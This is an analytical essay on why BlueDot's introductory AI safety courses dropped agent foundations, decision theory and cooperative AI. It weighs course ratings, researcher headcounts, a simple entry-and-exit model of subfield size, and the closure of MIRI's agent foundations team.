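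However, participants can rate only what they read, so these scores don't show that they would have disliked a week on agent foundations. BlueDot seems to have published no ratings for the 2023 week, and Jones admitted that it didn't have great statistics for its earlier courses. Poor ratings for that week would have been good evidence that designers dropped the topic because interest was waning. The attendance figures do suggest that the week was badly scheduled, since agent foundations always came near the end, and in 2023 perhaps half of the participants had stopped attending by then.

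Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain why BlueDot dropped theory, because it responded differently when participants struggled with interpretability. In March some participants, especially in less technical groups, found the interpretability readings hard, and an introduction to the subject tied for the lowest average rating on the course, 3.7. In June the interpretability session had the highest ratings but also drew the most complaints, because several people found it very hard. BlueDot asked for better introductions, and some participants suggested spreading the subject over two weeks. BlueDot also wrote its own introduction to scalable oversight when it couldn't find a good one.

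It could have done the same for embedded agency. The subject would have suited "teach-swap-explain", one of the activities participants liked best, in which each person researches a different topic, explains it to someone else and then discusses it with the group. Ngo's 2022 week, in which participants each picked one of three short pieces of theory, would have needed little change to use this activity. The difficulty of theory probably mattered less than how much the designers wanted people to learn it.

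When BlueDot Impact (2024) interviewed people on the June course, some suggested cutting theoretical content in favour of empirical work such as interpretability, which had engaged them most. One person wanted more theory and proposed a week on agent foundations and singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how neural networks learn. The interviews are weak evidence that low interest caused the omission, because BlueDot held them about six months after it dropped the week, and none of the people who had left the course early replied. A course without theory is also likely to retain people who don't want theory.

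The interviews also suggest why nobody added s-risks, although BlueDot never discussed the question. A designer still struggling to explain why AI might be catastrophic has little reason to add material on astronomical suffering. Jones worried that participants often failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks, and partly blamed the second session, the only one whose readings did not average above 4. Some participants thought the course paid too much attention to long-term risks, which sounded to them like science fiction, and an equal number thought it paid too little.

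### What happens to an optional reading

In March 2024 the further readings rarely had more than 20 readers each. Jones excluded readings that had previously been core or that an exercise mentioned, because they would have skewed the count. The low numbers do not seem to reflect poor quality. Participants gave 8,400 ratings to all the course's readings, with an average of 4.27, so the 2,282 ratings from outside the core must have averaged about 4.1, nearly as high as those for the required readings.

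A topic that moves from core to optional loses most of its audience. Almost everyone BlueDot interviewed had done all the required reading every week, often because they felt committed to their group. Participants aren't expected to do the optional readings, and their groups are unlikely to discuss them. Jones also concluded that BlueDot should put most of its effort into the core readings, so the optional ones were likely to be maintained less. A topic can disappear this way without anyone deciding that it is unimportant. The 2022 syllabus had one blog post on decision theory, which was optional from the start. If participants then behaved like those in 2024, hardly any of them read it.

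Jones objected to this reading of the numbers because some people may have read the optional material without ticking it off, and because the 20 who did tick it off might be the most engaged participants, whom the course should support. The second objection is especially relevant to theory, because agent foundations needs few researchers, and a future theorist may well open everything on the list. If so, making the topic optional would do little harm to recruitment, but removing it from the list could do a lot. Participants were more likely to search around a topic themselves than to open the optional readings, but a search about interpretability is unlikely to turn up embedded agency.

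### What a beginner can finish in 20 hours

Half of the June 2024 participants submitted a project, up from 36% in March and 17% in early 2023. BlueDot rated 56% of the submissions as high-quality, up from 42% in March. This means 28% of all participants produced a high-quality project, nearly twice the share in March. Jones judged the course by submissions, ratings and attendance because its real aim, getting more people to do useful work on AI safety, is slow and hard to measure. A designer who relies on these measures will tend to favour topics that beginners enjoy and can turn into a finished project.

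The project was meant to take about 20 hours, and some participants and a facilitator thought that was too little for anything substantial. In that time a beginner can try several variations of a known attack on an existing language model, count how often each one works, and have something to write up even if they all fail. A beginner who chose the five-and-ten problem would first have to learn enough logic to follow Löb's theorem, and might then spend the remaining hours on a definition that turns out not to work. They would most likely end up with an explanation of somebody else's result. Other participants could not help much, since participants already complained that feedback from people working in different areas was less useful.

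BlueDot accepted explainers, theoretical research and policy analyses as projects, although one participant worried that the project had to be machine learning engineering. The time limit still favoured experiments. It is unclear how much this influenced the decision to drop agent foundations, because the June figures came afterwards. Jones did not explain the rise in submissions. Attendance at the project sessions also improved, which Jones thought might be because groups stayed together for the project phase and received templates.

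Projects are an even worse explanation for why courses dropped cooperative AI. Within 20 hours, anyone who can prompt a language model could have had two of them haggle over a bag of rice, varied the information each one had, and counted the deals.

### The exchange about the removal

The most direct public discussion of the removal took place in the comments on *How Educational Courses Help Build Fields* (Jamie B, 2024), a forum post by a BlueDot co-founder that drew lessons for other fields from the history of AGI Safety Fundamentals. One commenter, prompted partly by the removal of agent foundations from the latest version of BlueDot's course, proposed a separate course on conceptual alignment. It would have two discussions a week and would be for people who had been reading about alignment for months or years, because the commenter thought conceptual work depends less on large numbers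 of people.

The same commenter thought BlueDot's decision was quite reasonable, arguing that shorter timelines (the expected wait for very powerful AI) make agent foundations less pressing. The commenter also thought that most people on an introductory course would gain little from the week so early on, and that a group left wondering why they were learning this would have a bad experience.

These reasons came from an outsider, and Jamie B, one of BlueDot's founders, neither confirmed nor disputed them. Jamie B replied with advice on designing the new course, such as stating the prerequisites and asking three to five experts what they considered most important in agent foundations. In another comment, Jamie B listed agent foundations among the questions that would be hard to work on if AI safety were no longer separate from research on current applications, so at least one founder thought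 the subject worth protecting.

The argument from timelines is that theory may take too long to be useful. Newcomers take years to reach a research post, and their results need more time to influence how people build AI. If very powerful systems arrive first, the work comes too late, whereas a better safety test for current models can help within months. The argument is strongest if powerful systems will resemble today's. If they differ enough that today's methods fail, theory is just as necessary under short timelines, though less likely to be ready in time.

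Short timelines also cannot explain both omissions, because they make cooperative AI more urgent. AI systems that belong to different people already interact, as BlueDot noted on its page about omitted areas, and they will probably interact more as they gain control of more resources.

Another critic, who had written a course on agent foundations, was less forgiving and saw BlueDot's syllabus as a route into empirical research and the safety teams of AI companies. The critic noted that three of the five items in its short introduction to the difficulty of alignment were about training models with human or AI feedback. Jones had described the aim of the full course in somewhat similar terms. When a participant complained that the last sessions focused too much on careers, Jones replied that the course was for people interested in doing technical AI safety research and that the careers material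 would stay. That aim does not by itself exclude theory, since agent foundations is also technical research.

Designers also tend to teach what they know. Boaz Barak, who teaches the course announced on Windows on Theory, is a Harvard professor and a part-time member of OpenAI's alignment team. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), Barak called the course a "tasting menu" and worried about a conflict of interest. It was easier to find speakers from OpenAI, and Barak knew more about topics such as deliberative alignment, a method for training models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. Barak tried to correct for this by inviting diverse speakers. A similar bias could affect any syllabus, even if its designer has nothing against theory.

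### Courses planned around jobs

BlueDot gave more explicit reasons for choosing topics in its later plans, but these came too late to explain the 2024 removal. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model whose results in coding, mathematics and general reasoning surprised experts, and BlueDot decided that its courses were not comprehensive enough for what was coming. BlueDot Impact (2025) interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety, asking how soon AI might pose major risks, how costly it would be to keep under control, how quickly bad actors would get hold of it, whether it would favour attackers or defenders, and how much evidence governments would need before acting. These questions concern strategy and urgency, and BlueDot did not report asking which problems in the theory of agents remained unsolved.

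The new courses follow the idea of defence in depth, in which several independent safeguards back each other up. BlueDot wanted to train people to prevent the creation of dangerous models, detect dangerous capabilities, constrain what models can do, help society withstand attacks, and adapt to the changes AI brings. It listed the specialists it had in mind for each goal. Alignment researchers appear beside control engineers and people who attack models to find their weaknesses, and philosophers appear only under adaptation, beside economists. Agent foundations could count as alignment research, but it could employ only about a handful of people, and BlueDot said the field needed a whole workforce, "not a handful of AI safety researchers".

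BlueDot advertised for specialists who would find the gaps in their area, recruit people to fill them, train those people and place them in jobs. The last step requires employers. After MIRI closed its agent foundations team, the subject had few vacancies, so a specialist could reasonably have left it out of a course however important it was. In that case, the shortage of jobs would have kept agent foundations off the syllabus and also put off newcomers who had never seen a syllabus. But the specialist was first supposed to ask what was blocking progress, and someone who thought the field lacked a theory of agents could have called that a gap.

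By autumn 2025 a shortage of jobs had become a problem for the whole field. BlueDot Impact wrote that more people were interested in AI safety than existing organisations could absorb, and it began running a short incubator to help participants start new ones. This could help a subfield without employers, since its founders could create their own jobs. But BlueDot planned to limit debate about when powerful AI will arrive and whether it will be good to the first day, and to have participants pitch to outside experts by the fifth. A participant could probably prepare a pitch for a new defence against cyberattacks by then, but would find it hard to prepare one for a theory of embedded agency.

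## Counts of researchers and papers by subfield

If leaving these subfields out of introductory courses shrank them, a headcount might show it. The most detailed headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which lists 70 technical AI safety research organisations and estimates the staff of each in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two half-time researchers count as one. The 67 organisations still active in 2025 had an estimated 604 FTEs.

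Eight of the 604, about 1.3%, worked on agent foundations: five at Dovetail Research, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal, all small independent groups. Multi-agent alignment, the category closest to cooperative AI, had eleven. Eight were in the research group of Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, and three were at Softmax, a company founded in 2025. Interpretability had 122. McAleese has no category for decision theory or s-risks, and lists the Center on Long-Term Risk, which has five FTEs, separately under non-technical organisations.

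MIRI's agent foundations team had another ten FTEs, but McAleese leaves them out of the active total because the team closed in 2024. Agent foundations therefore lost more than half of its counted researchers in the year BlueDot dropped it from the alignment course. The timing alone does not show that one caused the other.

### How McAleese estimated staff numbers

For each organisation, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made what McAleese calls an intuitive guess. Such guesses can differ a lot. A commenter on an earlier count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), noted that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence had 21 research fellows, many of whom worked at other organisations, and suggested counting five. In 2025 McAleese estimated 25 for the same centre.

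McAleese also assumed that each organisation had been the same size every year since its founding. A commenter who remembered the field in 2015 thought the resulting estimate of about 50 for that year was too high and guessed 30 at most. McAleese agreed and gave the example of Google DeepMind, which is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010 because it has about 30 now.

Under this assumption, a subfield can shrink only when an organisation closes. For 2023 it gives 522 FTEs in the whole field and 18 in agent foundations. The drop from 18 to eight is due entirely to the closure of MIRI's team. If Dovetail had stopped finding recruits because students no longer heard of its subject, McAleese's figures for earlier years would also have been lower, and no decline would have appeared.

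Dovetail seems to have grown. Its founder, Alex Altair, put its average size during 2024 at two FTEs in a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a survey of active research agendas. McAleese's figure for 2025 is five. An increase of three people is too small to show a trend, but it came just after the subfield lost its largest employer and its place on the course.

McAleese's count mostly omits researchers without an organisation. It lists only two people who work alone, and neither works on agent foundations. Abram Demski (co-author of the *Embedded Agency* series), his former MIRI colleague Sam Eisenstat, and the independent researcher Thane Ruthenis were still publishing on the subject in 2025. None of them seems to belong to a group in McAleese's agent foundations category, and including them would raise its total from eight to eleven. The closure of MIRI's team therefore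 probably removed more people from the count than from the subfield.

The total for the whole field is uncertain too. The Effective Altruism Forum version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives 620 active FTEs instead of 604, and the difference of 16 is twice the count for agent foundations. One reader named several organisations that McAleese had not heard of. Another pointed out that each revision had raised the estimates for past years and suspected that the current figure was 50 to 100% too low, though McAleese attributed part of the revisions to the change of method.

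Counts of AI safety researchers probably miss people at universities. In the forum thread *What happened to the 'only 400 people work in AI safety...'* (2024), McAleese suspected that the number of academics working on AI safety had grown faster than the staff of new organisations. Such omissions matter most for decision theory and cooperative AI, because much of that work is done in philosophy, economics and computer science departments. A philosopher who writes about Newcomb's problem might not appear in any list of AI safety organisations.

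### The annual reviews of research agendas

The 2024 survey belongs to an annual series that counts by research agenda instead of by organisation. The third in the series, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), collects papers and blog posts from the year to 30 November 2025 and includes guesses at how many people worked on each agenda. Its reviewers call it "shallow" because they spent only about two hours on each entry.

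The review lists ten outputs for agent foundations and gives no estimate of full-time-equivalent staff. Those ten are a little over 1% of its about 800 links, close to the subfield's share of staff in McAleese's count. By comparison, it lists 44 outputs for sparse coding, a single interpretability technique that breaks a network's internal activity into separate, recognisable features.

The number of outputs is a poor guide to the number of active researchers, because Cole Wyeth wrote or co-wrote four of the ten, including a paper with Marcus Hutter on how AIXI-like agents fail when they are part of their own environment. Another of the ten is Altair's report on a fellowship that Dovetail ran. If Wyeth had spent the year on something else, the subfield would have had 40% fewer outputs with no change in recruitment.

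The number also depends on where the reviewers drew the boundary. Arb Research gives separate entries to three closely related agendas:

- Tiling agents, which asks how an AI system could modify itself without losing its goals, has four outputs and between one and ten FTEs.
- The learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's attempt at a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI systems, has six outputs and three FTEs.
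- Natural abstractions, which asks whether different minds arrive at the same concepts, has ten outputs and between one and ten FTEs.

Adding them would triple the count of outputs, from ten to 30.

Decision theory has no entry of its own. The reviewers mention it only as one of several topics within agent foundations, and they list relevant papers elsewhere. For example, a set of test questions about Newcomb-like problems is under Conitzer's lab in 2024 and under "Tools for aligning multiple AIs" in 2025. Readers can't tell from either edition whether decision theory gained or lost researchers.

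Multi-agent work is easier to find, but its counts overlap. Arb Research estimates ten FTEs for theory about multiple AI systems and ten to 15 for tools to test and align them, with 12 outputs each. Together that would be 20 to 25 FTEs, about twice McAleese's eleven, but seven of the nine people named under tools are also named under theory, so the true number could be much lower. Some papers are also listed more than once, including one on commitments that other parties can verify, which appears under both multi-agent theory and a separate entry on social contracts.

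The table sets the estimates side by side. A range is the reviewers' own.

| Group or subfield | *Shallow review*, 2024 | McAleese, 2025 | Arb Research, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agent foundations team | Inactive | 10 FTEs, closed in 2024 | No entry |
| Dovetail | 2 FTEs | 5 FTEs | Part of agent foundations |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (CORAL) | 3 FTEs | 2 FTEs | 3 FTEs, 6 outputs |
| Agent foundations as a category | No single entry | 8 FTEs | 10 outputs, no FTE estimate |
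| Decision theory | No entry | No category | No entry |
| Conitzer's group | 1–10 FTEs | 8 FTEs | Part of multi-agent work |
| Multi-agent work as a category | Mixed with other topics | 11 FTEs | 10 FTEs (theory), 10–15 (tools), 24 outputs |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 10–50 FTEs | 5 FTEs, as non-technical | No entry |

The estimates for the Center on Long-Term Risk differ by at least a factor of two, and those for Dovetail by more, although Dovetail may have grown between estimates. Ranges such as "1–10" are even less useful for detecting change. In 2024 the reviewers grouped six agendas under "Understanding agency", and their estimates for these total between 6.5 and 42.5 FTEs, so the subfield could have lost half its people and stayed within that range.

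### Changes of category

The reviewers rearranged their categories between the 2024 and 2025 editions. In 2024, the theory section had a heading called "Understand cooperation", with entries for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Conitzer's lab and efforts to align AI with many people's values at once. In 2025, they made "Multi-agent first" a top-level section with six entries. They also defined agendas more by the type of solution and less by who led them, which may be why the Center on Long-Term Risk lost its entry. That entry was the only trace of s-risks in the 2024 categories, but its removal doesn't show that anyone stopped working on them.

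Some of the apparent boom in multi-agent research between the two editions is probably real, since Softmax is new and cooperative AI has gained its own training programmes. But the reviewers also collected far more material: about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. They explain the last increase by saying, "We looked harder and the field has grown." The field grew by about 20% a year, so most of the increase must have come from looking harder.

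More thorough searching helps some subfields more than others. According to *Methodology*, a page that accompanies the 2025 review, the reviewers searched for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and added the work of about 120 known researchers. They also went through every post on the Alignment Forum, where much of the work on agent foundations appears. But a paper on decision theory in a philosophy journal could easily use none of those phrases. The reviewers admit that they mostly catch "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which someone can already write a paper. Agent foundations often requires looking for the right definitions, and a year spent on that might produce nothing for them to list.

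Some entries also contain errors. A commenter from AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, found that the titles listed for all three of the company's outputs were invented, although the links led to real work. The reviewers had used language models to help process the links. They asked about 50 researchers to check entries in their own areas, which makes such errors less likely but evidently did not remove them all.

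### Paper counts move faster than headcounts

Researchers can take up a new topic within months, so a subfield can appear in paper counts almost at once. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) sorts AI companies' safety papers by approach and records none on controlling untrusted AI systems. A year later, Arb Research had an entry for AI control and named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among those working on it. The companies already employed people who could do this work, so the topic did not need a new generation of researchers.

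BlueDot added AI control to its course in June 2024, a few months before the report that found no company papers on it. Its designers were therefore not simply following what the companies published, though Redwood Research, a nonprofit, was already working on AI control. The timing is weak evidence against the idea that the syllabus only reflected the state of research.

Agent foundations could lose papers just as quickly if its existing researchers changed topic. A shortage of newcomers would take much longer to show in the counts, because researchers already in the field keep publishing and remain in the headcount until they leave.

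### Entry, exit and the size of a subfield

A simple model shows how slow the effect is. Let *S(t)* be the number of researchers in year *t*, *a* the fraction who leave each year, and *E* the number who enter. Then

*S(t + 1) = (1 − a) S(t) + E*.

Suppose a subfield has 40 researchers, and each year 10% leave and four join, so the headcount stays at 40. If a change in the courses halves the number joining to two a year, the headcount falls to 0.9 × 40 + 2 = 38 after one year, 36.2 after two and 34.6 after three. The headcount has then fallen by less than 14%, although recruitment fell by 50%.

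The number of researchers stops falling when exits equal entrants (*aS = E*), so it settles at *S = E/a*. With two entrants a year and a 10% exit rate, that is 20 researchers. The gap between the current number and 20 shrinks by a tenth each year, so the number doesn't drop below 30, the halfway point, until the seventh year. Counts from the first few years would therefore show little of the large eventual loss.

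The delay between taking a course and getting a paid post hides the effect for longer. If the delay is two years, people who would have found agent foundations on the March 2024 course would have started work in 2026, so a 2025 count would be 40 researchers whether or not the omission mattered. The groups that kept the default governance week in early 2023 missed the subject a year earlier, so any resulting loss of recruits could just have begun to affect the count in 2025. In the example, even halving that year's entrants would lower the headcount by only two, which is less than the difference between the two estimates for Dovetail.

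Small counts are also hard to interpret because they vary randomly. If an average of four people a year enter a subfield independently of one another, about one year in four will have two entrants or fewer by chance alone. A single low year is therefore weak evidence of a real change, even if the count is exact.

The same model nearly rules out the omission as the cause of the fall in McAleese's count. If 10% of the 18 researchers left each year and nobody entered, the count would take nearly eight years to reach eight. If 20% left each year, it would take more than three and a half years. The count fell from 18 to eight in a single year, because one employer closed its team.

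The exit rates here are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones for agent foundations. Entrants and exits are also not independent. The loss of jobs at MIRI may have reduced *E* in 2024, regardless of any syllabus. If a future headcount showed too few newcomers, it would still be unclear whether potential recruits had never heard of the subject or could not find jobs in it.

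### A falling share and a falling number

McAleese estimates that technical AI safety grows by about 21% a year. At that rate, a subfield that stays the same size would lose half its share of the field in just over three and a half years. To keep its 1.3% share, agent foundations would have to replace the researchers who leave and also grow by 21% a year. With eight researchers and a 10% annual exit rate, that would take about 2.5 entrants a year, compared with 0.8 to stay the same size.

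By McAleese's figures, the share of agent foundations fell from 3.4% in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025. If MIRI's team had stayed open, growth in other subfields would still have reduced the share to 2.9%, so about a quarter of the decline came from that growth and the rest from the team's closure. Interpretability rose from 65 FTEs to 122, mostly through two new organisations, Goodfire and Transluce. Most of this change is new money and new people going to empirical work, and very little of it looks like people abandoning theory for experiments. The new money and people would have reduced the share of agent foundations even if every introductory course had kept the subject.

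By contrast, multi-agent alignment grew from eight FTEs in 2023 (1.5% of the field) to eleven in 2025 (1.8%). Softmax accounts for all of the increase, so it could easily be an accident of which organisations McAleese knew about. Still, the count shows no sign that cooperative AI shrank, even though BlueDot dropped its last reading on the subject in the same redesign that removed agent foundations. Employers and funders seem to have mattered more than the syllabus over this short period.

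A subfield's falling share is poor evidence that newcomers lost interest, because the subfield could attract as many people as ever while others attracted more. A falling share might still be a reason to worry, because applicants for fellowships and grants compete with the rest of the field, and a student who meets 100 alignment researchers will probably meet one or two who work on agent foundations.

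The most useful count would record when each person entered. In the worked example, the number of entrants halves as soon as the omission takes effect, while the headcount falls by only 5% in the first year. A list of researchers and the dates of their first paid posts would therefore show a problem years before a headcount did. McAleese and the annual reviewers recorded organisations, agendas and approximate sizes, but not these dates. In a subfield of eight or eleven people, someone could compile the list by asking them.

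## How researchers entered agent foundations and decision theory

Nobody seems to have compiled a record of when people entered agent foundations, but the programmes that trained them published some figures. Until 2020, MIRI ran most of those programmes and was also the subfield's main employer. A newcomer could go from MIRI's reading list to its summer programme, then to an internship and a paid job, without dealing with any other organisation. This kept the route simple, but MIRI could close every step if it changed its mind.

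### MIRI's programmes before 2021

MIRI's research guide listed the mathematics readers should learn, and Garrabrant's fixed point exercises gave them problems to work on. MIRI recommended both in its 2018 fundraiser, and Ngo later suggested the exercises to BlueDot participants. Independent groups around the world ran MIRIx workshops on the same problems. MIRI hired new researchers only after some looser involvement, such as attending a workshop.

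From 2015 to 2019 MIRI also ran an annual summer programme with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. In 2017, 50 people applied for 20 places. In 2018, more than 170 applied for 30 (MIRI 2018), so the acceptance rate fell from 40% to less than 18%. The 2018 programme lasted two and a half weeks and was more mathematical than the previous one. Applications rose well before the Cambridge course opened to online applicants, so these people were not drawn to MIRI's problems by an introductory course.

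MIRI hosted nine research interns in 2018, for about two and a half months each. The summer interns attended the fellows programme and worked mostly on tiling agents, a problem about self-modification. The internships cost about $170,000, or roughly $19,000 per person. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), MIRI wanted to hire three of the nine and had made offers to two. That is a high yield for a training programme, but it shows only how many interns MIRI wanted to hire, and MIRI did not say which of them would work on theory.

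Demski and Garrabrant began *Embedded Agency* in 2018, the year LessWrong's developers launched a test version of the AI Alignment Forum. Anyone could read the series without applying, so the forum route left no application records, and nobody knows how many researchers the series drew in. It is probably the subfield's most widely read work, and it is the one that introductory courses later assigned.

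### The turn to engineering

In 2017 MIRI began a set of research projects that required building software, and it soon wanted a much larger team. Its *2018 Update* (2018) explained why software engineers should apply and why MIRI would no longer publish most results by default. The new projects called for skills that MIRI described as a lot easier to hire for than those needed in agent foundations. So MIRI found theorists hard to recruit, even though a mathematical summer programme had drawn 170 applicants.

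MIRI put its recruiting effort into AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of workshops that paid all participants' expenses, and ran eight of them in 2018. One participant, Ben Weinstein-Raun, a former engineer at a self-driving car company, joined the staff full-time. Four others became interns, and MIRI thought that about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year. Weinstein-Raun was one of three research hires in 2018, along with Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer. MIRI had aimed to add ten researchers by the end of 2019, but by the spring of that year it thought six to eight more likely.

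MIRI added few theorists, if any, in the year it recruited hardest. Agent foundations stayed a priority, but the people already there did most of the work. MIRI was the subfield's main employer, and it was mostly hiring other people three years before the first syllabus existed, which counts against blaming the later shortage of theorists on a syllabus.

Some researchers who entered through theory later moved to other work. Evan Hubinger was a MIRI intern when he wrote a paper, with Garrabrant and three others, on what happens when training produces a system that has its own goals. By 2020 he was on MIRI's staff, and his biggest project compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI with methods similar to current ones. He also mentored two newcomers, one of whom, Mark Xu, wrote about whether the standard method for training neural networks would produce deceptive ones. Hubinger would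 count as a loss in a headcount of agent foundations, although the theory programme trained him and he kept working on its questions.

In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* quoted Soares, then MIRI's executive director, as writing that the engineering work begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort, partly because progress was too slow for a field with a deadline. Some staff left. MIRI had spent more than $7.4 million that year.

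The statement was about the engineering projects, though many readers took it as a verdict on agent foundations. The same update listed two pieces of theory, Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, as the year's most interesting public work. In Cartesian frames, the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one divides up the world. Infra-Bayesianism is a way of reasoning when the true environment may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner can consider, which is Emmy's situation because she is smaller than her world.

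The pandemic had stopped the workshops for computer scientists, and they had not resumed by autumn 2021, mainly because MIRI had ended the research they recruited for. The Cambridge course was therefore assigning "Embedded Agents" to every participant at a time when MIRI's own recruitment had largely stopped. For a year or two, the course may have been one of the few organised programmes that introduced newcomers to the subject.

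### Policy, and the end of the team

In January 2024 MIRI announced that public communication and policy would be its top priority. According to MIRI's Harlan Stewart (2024), the organisation had become increasingly pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a long while. It planned to hire communications staff and build a team of five to eight people to work on the technical side of regulation. It also said it would continue to support several technical research programmes.

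At the end of June 2024, Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team left MIRI to work as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI. According to MIRI, rapid progress in AI had made them increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus or making it a separate group that would use MIRI's legal status but raise its own money, and decided against both.

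A shortage of money does not explain the decision, because MIRI expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years, and was expanding its other teams (MIRI, 2024).

One reader of the announcement had drafted an open letter against the closure, arguing that the research might become critical if AI systems could soon help with it. After talking to the team, this reader decided that its members would be better off in an organisation devoted to their work, where they could set their own agenda and budget, than in one that had lost hope in the research. But the team had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda, so an umbrella body for individual researchers was the most likely arrangement. That would explain why McAleese's list of organisations includes no successor to the team.

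### MIRI's decisions and the syllabus

The table sets these events beside the changes to the BlueDot course.

| Date | MIRI and agent foundations | The BlueDot course |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *Embedded Agency* appears; MIRI recruits mainly engineers | Did not exist |
| December 2020 | MIRI gives up on its engineering projects but continues agent foundations | About to open to online applicants |
| 2021 | MIRI's recruiting workshops do not resume | Embedded agency is core reading |
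| 2022 | MIRI funds agent foundations as one of several long shots | Agent foundations shrinks to under half an hour of core reading |
| Early 2023 | No change | Agent foundations becomes an alternative to governance |
| January 2024 | MIRI puts policy and communication first | No alignment course running |
| March 2024 | Team still at MIRI | Agent foundations disappears |
| End of June 2024 | Team leaves | Appears on the page of topics not covered |

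BlueDot's omission of the subject and MIRI's closure of the team did not cause each other. BlueDot dropped the subject three months before the team left MIRI, but Soares and Yudkowsky made the decision to close it, and after many years of work on the problem they did not need a syllabus to judge it. BlueDot's new course was already running when MIRI announced the closure. BlueDot's designers may have noticed MIRI's change of priorities in January, but they had already made the week optional by then.

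A common cause, the speed of AI progress, fits these dates better. MIRI cited it as its reason, and it also gave course designers much new empirical material to teach. BlueDot never gave its reasons, so only MIRI's part of this explanation is on record. MIRI had also begun to look elsewhere in 2017, long before ChatGPT, so the rise of language models can explain the end of the team but hardly the first loss of momentum.

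### Demski after MIRI

*Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) describes how the closure affected Demski, who published it a little over a month after losing his post. Discussions about the team's future had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and grant and job applications took up more. He had no funding yet, but he intended to continue with roughly the same research because people inside and outside MIRI had told him he would do better to do so than to switch to something else.

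He set up a page on Patreon, where supporters pledge regular payments. One reader pointed out that even at the highest level he would need hundreds of supporters to make a salary, which was a lot for so small a community. He added higher levels, and someone promptly took one at $500.

By January 2026 Demski had obtained grants and donations for 2025 and 2026, and he was asking for money for 2027 through Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects (*Understanding Trust project update*, 2026). He had earlier spent months without a salary, even though he co-wrote the subfield's best-known introduction. A newcomer with no published work would probably have waited longer for funding or taken a job in interpretability.

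The change helped recruitment in one way. Demski had come to feel burned out by MIRI's secrecy. He thought private research lacked feedback and moved more slowly, and he wanted to work in the open. In spring 2025 he took on four people through AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers join a researcher's project. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became co-authors of his paper "Understanding Trust". He had drafted it the year before, so their co-authorship is weaker evidence of their training than it might seem. The weekly meetings continued after the project ended and are open to others.

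The paper is about tiling, which Demski now frames as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. An AI that can rewrite itself has to trust the version it is about to create. If that version is smarter, the AI cannot predict the new version's every move and has to rely on general knowledge of its goals. People face the same difficulty with an AI more capable than they are. "Understanding Trust" treated self-modification as a special class of actions whose effects the agent knows for certain. A second paper, "Communication & Trust" (2025), assumed instead that any action might disrupt the agent's own reasoning. This is more realistic for an agent like Emmy, who could damage her own hardware by moving the wrong box.

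### New programmes since 2024

Several small organisations, including Dovetail and CORAL, took over parts of what MIRI used to do. ALTER (2024), an Israeli nonprofit that had hosted work on infra-Bayesianism, was separating that research from its other projects in 2024. It reported that participants in MATS, the mentoring programme, had contributed to the research, including a piece on haggling between infra-Bayesian agents. It also had high hopes for a new funding stream from ARIA, a British government research agency. Government funding for this kind of mathematics would be a real change, since the subfield had relied on philanthropy.

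Iliad, which organises events on the mathematics of alignment, held its third Agent Foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. It planned for about 35 people over five days, according to *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*. That is several times the number McAleese counted as working on agent foundations. Some attendees were presumably students or researchers with posts in other fields, whom a count of organisations misses.

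The most ambitious replacement is AFFINE, a month-long residential seminar that began in spring 2026 in a Czech chateau. Its creator, Mateusz Bagiński, studied cognitive science and worked as a programmer before moving into alignment. According to the funding application *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, he taught himself, helped write a public reference site, took part in hackathons, and eventually settled on agent foundations as the most important and neglected field that suited him. The application does not mention an introductory course.

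The organisers had trouble persuading the 30 participants, who kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted, that nobody would judge them on output. One attendee said that halfway through, the organisers called a compulsory meeting to say that far too much effort was going into presentable results and too little into alignment itself. Participants did most of the teaching themselves, using an app to mark which topics they could explain to others. They also attended talks, including one on problems with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice.

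*AFFINE a retrospective* (2026) reports that, a month after the seminar, participants rated how strongly they would recommend it at 9.1 out of 10 on average, and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. The organisers added that the numbers don't matter. They are right to be wary, because ratings after one month can't show whether any participant will be doing theoretical research in three years. One of the mentors was Ngo, who had earlier reduced the time given to the subject on the Cambridge course.

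MATS offers a more conventional route. Demski mentored a stream there in summer 2026. MATS's *Abram Demski* describes it as agent foundations with a second, more speculative line of work, which is to guess what advice a finished theory would give engineers and use those guesses to suggest experiments on present-day systems. Participants could leave with something an AI company would recognise as useful. That may make them easier to attract but also easier to lose to other subfields, as when Hubinger's attention at MIRI shifted to machine learning.

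### Applicants, mentors or salaries

Most of these programmes published how many places they had, and fewer published anything about results.

| Programme | Applicants | Places | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI summer fellows, 2017 | 50 | 20 | No figure |
| MIRI summer fellows, 2018 | Over 170 | 30 | Write-ups and collaborations |
| MIRI workshops for computer scientists, 2018 | No figure | Eight workshops | One hire, four interns |
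| MIRI internships, 2018 | No figure | 9 | Job offers to two |
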